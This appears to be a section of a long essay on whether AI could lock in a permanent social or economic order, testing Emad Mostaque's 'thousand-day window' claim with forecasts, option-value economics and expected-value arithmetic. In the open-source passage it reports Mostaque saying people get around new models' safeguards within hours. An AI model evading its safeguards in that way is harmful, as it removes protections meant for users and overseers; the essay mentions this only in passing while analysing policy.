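In a 2021 post titled *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, Karnofsky called his earlier treatment of the subject "pretty hand-wavy". He had claimed that AI could lead to societies that stay the same for billions of years. He still expected technology to reduce most causes of change, including death, natural disasters and a government's limited ability to monitor its territory. He made an exception for competition, because a government with complete control at home could still face attack from abroad, and better technology would strengthen the attackers too.

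He gave three reasons why competition might end anyway. The first country to automate research could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months. This would require rivals to fail to steal the technology, which the AI Futures forecasters consider unlikely at present security levels. Alternatively, the major powers could negotiate a division of territory, including in space, if all sides could check each other's promises. MacAskill suggests that countries could build AI to enforce a treaty, if each could inspect the other's systems well enough to know what they would do. Finally, defense could become so much easier than attack that nobody would try to conquer anyone, though he acknowledges that past defensive advantages, such as castles and trenches, were always temporary.

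Competition could also determine society's path. Karnofsky thinks it could fill the galaxy with whichever beings work hardest and fight best, a predictable result that no one chose. Assadi makes a similar argument in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, citing the rise of agriculture as a major change that competition produced without anyone choosing it. He names three conditions that could stop competition from determining the future: a world government, strong cooperation among countries, or a strong advantage for defenders. Nearly the same conditions would make deliberate lock-in easier. People who fear a permanent regime may therefore want the opposite policies from people who fear endless competition, and the need to act before it's too late doesn't settle which policies to adopt.

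Hanson expects any power that dominates Earth to face alien competitors in roughly a billion years, and the aging Sun will make the planet uninhabitable on a similar timescale. These limits on how long a regime could last are a fair objection to the word "forever", but they hardly matter to anyone alive now, and a regime that lasted only ten thousand years would still outlast recorded history.

### From an event to a date

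These arguments all tie permanence to events, such as the arrival of AGI or one power's monopoly of force, rather than to dates, so setting a deadline requires a forecast of when the event will happen. MacAskill cites Metaculus forecasts of a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and 90% by 2100. But the Metaculus questions described earlier require a single system that passes a list of tests, whereas an institution that could do without human workers would need AI much closer to HLMI.

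The choice of forecast can change the estimated chance of permanent lock-in by a factor of several. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that it takes ten years after AI can do all human work to develop a stable institution, and that there is then a 25% chance that someone builds one immediately. For this to happen by 2050, the AI has to arrive by 2040. Under the constant-hazard formula, the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 implies a chance of about 46% for HLMI by 2040, and about 14% for full automation of labor. The chance of permanent lock-in by 2050 is then about 12% using the HLMI forecast and about 3% using the full automation forecast, although the two survey questions are nearly the same.

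The ten-year delay is at least as uncertain. Finnveden and colleagues don't claim that stable institutions would be feasible as soon as AGI exists, and they think a society could become stable so gradually that there is no sharp moment when its values lock in. MacAskill's idea of escape velocity implies that the last good chance to stop a government could come years before AGI, if that government can hold on until better technology arrives. He thinks it may already be possible for someone to start this process. A forecast for AGI therefore doesn't give a date for the point of no return, which could come well before AGI, long after it, or never.

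## How to test a claim that a path locks in within a fixed period

Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager who founded Stability AI, predicts in *The Last Economy* (2025) that AI will soon make most human work economically worthless. He says society has roughly a thousand days to choose what comes next, and allows that it could be 800 days or 1,200, but not 10,000.

Mostaque's *The Last Economy* came out on 22 August 2025. From that date, 800 days end on 31 October 2027, 1,000 days on 18 May 2028 and 1,200 days on 4 December 2028. Nearly half of the thousand days had passed by the start of December 2026. To his credit, Mostaque hasn't moved the date. In a November 2025 interview on the podcast The Tea with Myriam François, he spoke of about 900 days, which also end in May 2028.

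*The Thousand-Day Window*, the book's introduction, describes three possible futures and claims that no others would be stable. The first, expected if nothing changes, is "digital feudalism", in which a few corporations control AI and everyone else lives on a basic income. In the second, frightened countries each retreat behind their own AI systems. The third, which the introduction favors, is "human symbiosis", in which everyone shares AI and uses it for their own purposes.

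### A deadline that was real

Some warnings that a path will lock in by a deadline are correct. In 1960 UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, appealed for help to save the temples of Abu Simbel in southern Egypt, which the new Aswan High Dam was going to flood. Engineers cut the temples into blocks and had rebuilt them on higher ground by 1968. The campaign had good answers to six questions that apply to any deadline claim.

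| Question | Answer at Abu Simbel |
|---|---|
| What exactly becomes fixed? | The temples end up at the bottom of a lake |
| By what mechanism? | The dam holds back the Nile, and the water damages the sandstone |
| What would it cost to undo? | Egypt would have to drain the lake, and the carvings might be ruined anyway |
| Why this period? | The building schedule and the river's flow determine when the water arrives |
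| What would people see if the claim were false? | The water would stop rising below the temples |
| What does acting before the date change? | Engineers can move the temples while they are still dry |

The order matters because later answers depend on earlier ones. For example, nobody can estimate how hard a change would be to undo before knowing what the change is.

### What becomes fixed, and how

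Mostaque has given two answers about what becomes fixed. In the book, the window is the period in which the economic transition becomes irreversible. But when François asked him what would become irreversible, he replied that the window was "actually not about irreversibility" and had more to do with people's economic value. He expected that within about 900 days, AI would do any job that people can do at a screen better than they can. He added that employers could then replace these workers, but wouldn't necessarily do so.

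The second answer is a forecast of what AI will be able to do, like the AGI forecasts described earlier. It could come true without making anything permanent. Interviewers have added other versions. François introduced the window as the time left before people can no longer slow AI down or control its direction. On Impact Theory, host Tom Bilyeu told listeners that AI would make the entire structure of the economy obsolete in the next thousand days. The book's version is the one worth testing here because, of Mostaque's two answers, only that one would create a deadline.

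Mostaque proposes price as one mechanism. *The Last Economist*, a sympathetic article by Uzwyshyn, gives his comparison as about $70 an hour for human mental work and $0.36 for equivalent work by AI, figures Uzwyshyn calls illustrative. If they were accurate, AI would already be nearly 200 times cheaper, and employers would have no reason to wait until 2028. Something other than price must be holding them back, such as unreliable AI or the time it takes to reorganize a company, so the price gap can't explain the date. It also can't explain permanence, since a government could tax the owners of cheap AI and share out the money.

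The other mechanism is that a leading AI service attracts more users, which helps it improve and attract still more. This is a better candidate for lock-in, because Arthur's model of competing technologies shows how such a lead can become self-sustaining. Ugo Bardi, who writes about how complex systems collapse, praises this part of Mostaque's book in *Artificial Intelligence: A Magic Wand to Solve all Our Problems?*, but objects that Mostaque borrows terms from physics without any equations or model. He thinks complex systems under stress tend to overshoot and then crash, and seldom settle into one of three well-defined states.

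Bardi also complains that Mostaque ignores shortages of energy, metals and cooling water. Shortages would probably delay the transition, but a delay wouldn't make it reversible. The missing model is a more serious problem, because without one nobody can check why there should be three stable futures rather than some other number. Intelligent Internet, Mostaque's current company, promised in its release announcement, *The Last Economy*, that mathematical proofs and empirical findings would follow in stages.

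### What it would cost to undo

A change can be sudden and still be easy to reverse. Mostaque compares the economy to a pot of water on a stove, and writes that you can turn down the heat before the water boils, but afterward it will become steam whatever you do. This is wrong about water, because you can turn off the stove under a boiling pot, and steam turns back into water when it cools. Even with the stove on, boiling the pot dry takes nearly seven times as much energy as heating it from room temperature to boiling point. A boiled egg would have been a better comparison, since cooling doesn't make it raw again.

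How hard it would be to leave digital feudalism would depend on who controlled the government. The United States broke up Standard Oil in 1911 and AT&T's telephone monopoly in the 1980s, after each had dominated its industry for decades. To stop governments from doing the same to AI companies, the owners would need one of the routes to lasting power described in the previous section, and the claim that they would have one needs its own evidence.

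*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores a similar outcome, in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho treats this as a tail risk (unlikely but extreme), whereas Mostaque expects digital feudalism by default.

Mostaque also thinks economies are recovering more slowly from crises and becoming more erratic, which he takes as signs of an approaching transition. Jackson and Rye, in *Recovery or renewal*, looked for this slowing in economic growth data. They concluded that a system is easier to guide into a new state when the forces pulling it back to its old one are weak. If they are right, slow recovery is a reason to think people can steer the economy now, but it doesn't show that they will be unable to in 2028.

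### Why a thousand days

François asked twice where the number came from. Mostaque first said that the book came out a thousand days after the release of ChatGPT. That is close enough (it was 996), but there's no reason for the next stage of AI to take as long as the last one.

His second answer was that he had extrapolated several trends, including the length of task that AI can complete. He put this at about ten seconds at the start of 2025 and seven hours by November, which is more than 11 doublings in less than 11 months, or about one a month. Kokotajlo, who expects faster progress than most forecasters, assumes a doubling every four months. At Mostaque's pace, AI would have been completing tasks that take a person a working year by the summer of 2026. No measured system came close to that.

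The slower rate supports Mostaque better. Starting from seven hours in November 2025 and doubling every four months, AI would reach year-long tasks in about August 2028, within his range. But that date depends on choosing year-long tasks as the threshold. If the economy passed its point of no return when AI could do hundred-hour tasks, the same trend would give March 2027, and if it took ten-year tasks, September 2029. Mostaque's trends may be real, but he needs a reason to think that the economy becomes impossible to steer at one particular level of AI capability. A Goodreads reviewer complained that there was "no evidence" for the book's thousand days, which is fair about the threshold, though a little harsh on the trends.

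### What would count against it

A point of no return can pass unnoticed, so it is hard to know what to look for on 5 December 2028, the day after the longest window closes. Stating the window as a range of 800 to 1,200 days does not prevent a test.

Mostaque has made one prediction that is easy to check. In the 2026 interview *Emad Mostaque Has A 50% P(Doom) & A Plan To Lower It*, Shapira got him to agree that American unemployment would reach at least 6.4% by April 2028, up from 4.4% in February 2026. Mostaque expected the rise for young graduates to be five points larger. Shapira admitted that he had lost $200 on a similar bet, having predicted in 2023 that unemployment would rise by at least two points within a year or two.

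This prediction tests whether AI has a large effect on jobs, and its failure would count against Mostaque's view of how fast that effect will come. If it came true, that would be little evidence that the effect is permanent, because American unemployment reached 10% in 2009 and almost 15% in April 2020, and both times it fell below 4% within about a decade.

A claim of permanence rules out certain reversals, so a fair test would name some in advance. Mostaque could predict, for example, that after 2028 no government will manage to break up a leading AI company or tax it heavily, and that no newcomer will overtake the leaders. If any of these happened in 2030, he would have been wrong. If none had happened by 2050, his claim would look much stronger, although governments might have chosen not to act.

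### What acting in time would change

Mostaque wants governments to replace GDP with a broader measure of society's health, and wants everyone to have a personal AI. He also proposes a second currency alongside ordinary money. According to Mindstone's *1,000 Days to Rethink Everything?*, a talk about the book, he would start with small local projects that others could copy, just as the Renaissance began in Florence and spread across Europe.

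This is a sensible way to try out untested ideas, but it fits badly with the May 2028 deadline. The Renaissance took generations to spread, and a few successful towns probably won't be enough unless the world has more time than he thinks.

The speaker at Mindstone found "gaping" holes in Mostaque's book but still recommended preparing for what it describes, whether it takes 1,000 days or 100,000. He advised automating tedious tasks and learning to use AI tools, which would be useful even if Mostaque were wrong. That advice is reasonable, but the thousand-day deadline doesn't support it if following it is equally worthwhile with 100,000 days left.

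### Multiplying the chances

The chance that a path locks in within a fixed period is the chance that the AI arrives within that period, multiplied by the chance that it has the predicted effect if it does arrive, and by the chance that the effect is irreversible.

Forecasts can supply the first of these probabilities. The LEAP experts' answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. If the hazard rate is constant over the 24 years to 2050, the chance of AGI in any thousand days, or 2.74 years, is 1 − 0.6^(2.74/24), which is about 6%. For the roughly 530 days that remained in December 2026, it is about 3%. Someone who agrees with Lifland and colleagues that a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027 would put the first probability above 50%.

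No survey gives the other two, so the next table uses invented values for them, including a 50% chance that AI has the predicted effect if it arrives.

| Chance that the effect is irreversible | Lock-in if the chance of arrival is 6% | Lock-in if the chance of arrival is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.15% | 1.25% |
| 20% | 0.6% | 5% |
| 80% | 2.4% | 20% |

With a 20% chance of irreversibility, the answer is 0.6% for someone who relies on LEAP and 5% for someone who expects rapid progress. The two columns aren't strictly comparable because they concern different kinds of AI, and the 50% chance of a large effect may fit one better than the other.

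It may also be generous for both. If the transition has to finish within the thousand days, AI that arrives in the last few months will have little time to spread through the economy. But the probabilities may rise together, because a world in which AI arrives very soon has had less time to prepare, so the effect could be larger and harder to undo.

The answer changes by a factor of 16 down a column and by a factor of about 8 across a row. Forecasters have spent years studying the difference between the columns but have hardly begun to study the difference between the rows, which matters at least as much if these ranges are realistic.

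### A cliff or a steady loss

A fixed deadline implies that people keep their full chance to steer until a certain day and then lose all of it. They could instead face a risk each year that an event such as a coup or a runaway monopoly takes that chance away. If this hazard rate is 5% a year, each year of delay removes 5% of whatever chance remains, and no single day matters more than the day before. After five years, 77% of the original chance is left, after ten years 60%, and after twenty years 36%.

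At that rate, 87% of the chance would remain after a thousand days. For 90% of it to disappear in that time, the hazard rate would have to be about 57% a year.

The urgency of acting depends on whether people face a known deadline or a hazard, meaning that lock-in could happen at any time. If the deadline is five years away and the job takes two years, they can study the problem for three years and still finish on time. After that, any further delay means missing the deadline, when the job is no longer worth doing. With a hazard, waiting raises the risk from the start that lock-in will happen before they finish, but acting late is still worthwhile if it hasn't happened yet.

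Whether to wait then depends on how much people would learn. Suppose a law would have a 50% chance of working if a government passed it now. A year of research would raise that to 55%, but there is a 5% chance that it will be too late by then. Waiting gives 0.95 × 55%, or about 52%, so it's slightly better to wait. If the chance of being too late were 30%, waiting would give only 38.5%, and the government should pass the law now.

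Even if a real cliff exists, anyone who doesn't know where it is can only treat it as a hazard, with some chance of lock-in each year. A regulator watching Arthur's market, for example, could only estimate the chance that it would reach its point of no return in a given year. AI might be similar, and the hazard could grow as AI improves. If it began at 2% and doubled every year, the chance that society could still steer would fall to about half after five years, with most of the drop in the last two. A rising hazard is probably the most defensible form of Mostaque's warning, since it justifies urgency without claiming to know the date.

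### When waiting is worth something

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the decision to develop a piece of wilderness. A developer who waits can still build later, but building destroys the wilderness permanently. If people will learn more about what the wilderness is worth, they should be more reluctant to build now than a comparison of average benefits would suggest, because waiting has an option value.

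Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one of their examples, a factory costs $1,600 and produces one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 now, but next year the price will change permanently to $300 or $100, with equal odds. At an interest rate of 10%, building the factory now is worth $600 on average. Waiting a year, and building only if the price goes up, is worth $773.

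If there is a 25% chance that a rival will take the only suitable site during that year, waiting is worth only three-quarters of $773, or about $580, and the company should build immediately. Waiting is better only when the option is likely enough to remain available.

Governments can lose options on AI by waiting or by acting too hastily. If they wait, a company may become too powerful to regulate, or too few people may still know how to do the work that AI has taken over. A hasty treaty that created a powerful global regulator, with no means of abolishing it, would be very hard to undo if the regulator turned out to be corrupt.

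Mostaque's own remedy raises this problem. He wants to give everyone open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, so that a few companies can't control it. Stable Diffusion and Stability AI's other open models have been downloaded more than 300 million times, according to Intelligent Internet. If a much more capable model were released this way and turned out to be dangerous, nobody could recall the copies. Mostaque told Shapira that he sees a 50% chance of AI killing everyone and that people get around the safeguards on new models within hours. Keeping AI closed has dangers too, but a company can still release a closed model later.

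The philosopher David Collingridge described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission in the early days of the motor car, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

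People who set deadlines for AI usually consider only half of this dilemma, that control gets harder with time. That is often true, but early action can miss the real problem. The commission could have recommended strict, permanent rules about dust without doing anything about traffic or pollution. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct. For AI, that could mean a law that requires companies to report on their most capable models and expires after three years unless legislators renew it. Such a law would leave later governments free to change course and give them better information for doing so.

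### Small chances and large stakes

A 0.6% chance of lock-in may still justify expensive precautions. Suppose a permanent bad outcome would be as harmful as losing ten years of the world's output, about $1,000 trillion. A $100 billion precaution that removed a quarter of the risk would lower the chance of that outcome by 0.15 percentage points. That reduction would be worth $1.5 trillion, or 15 times the precaution's cost.

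The obvious objection is that this reasoning can justify any alarm. A campaigner whose claim is a hundred times less likely can make up for it by describing a loss a hundred times as large. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet, promises an astronomical reward in return, and can offset any doubt you have by promising more.

It is better to ask for evidence that the precaution works than to reject all small probabilities, which would also rule out fire insurance. If the precaution in the example removed a thousandth of the risk instead of a quarter, it would be worth only $6 billion, and the $100 billion spent on it would do more good elsewhere. Whether the precaution works is the last of the six questions, and people can forget to ask it when the outcome sounds frightening enough.

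The risks of the precaution also count. If a regulator created to prevent lock-in had a 0.1% chance of causing an equally bad and permanent outcome, two-thirds of its benefit would disappear, and at 0.2% the world would be safer without it.
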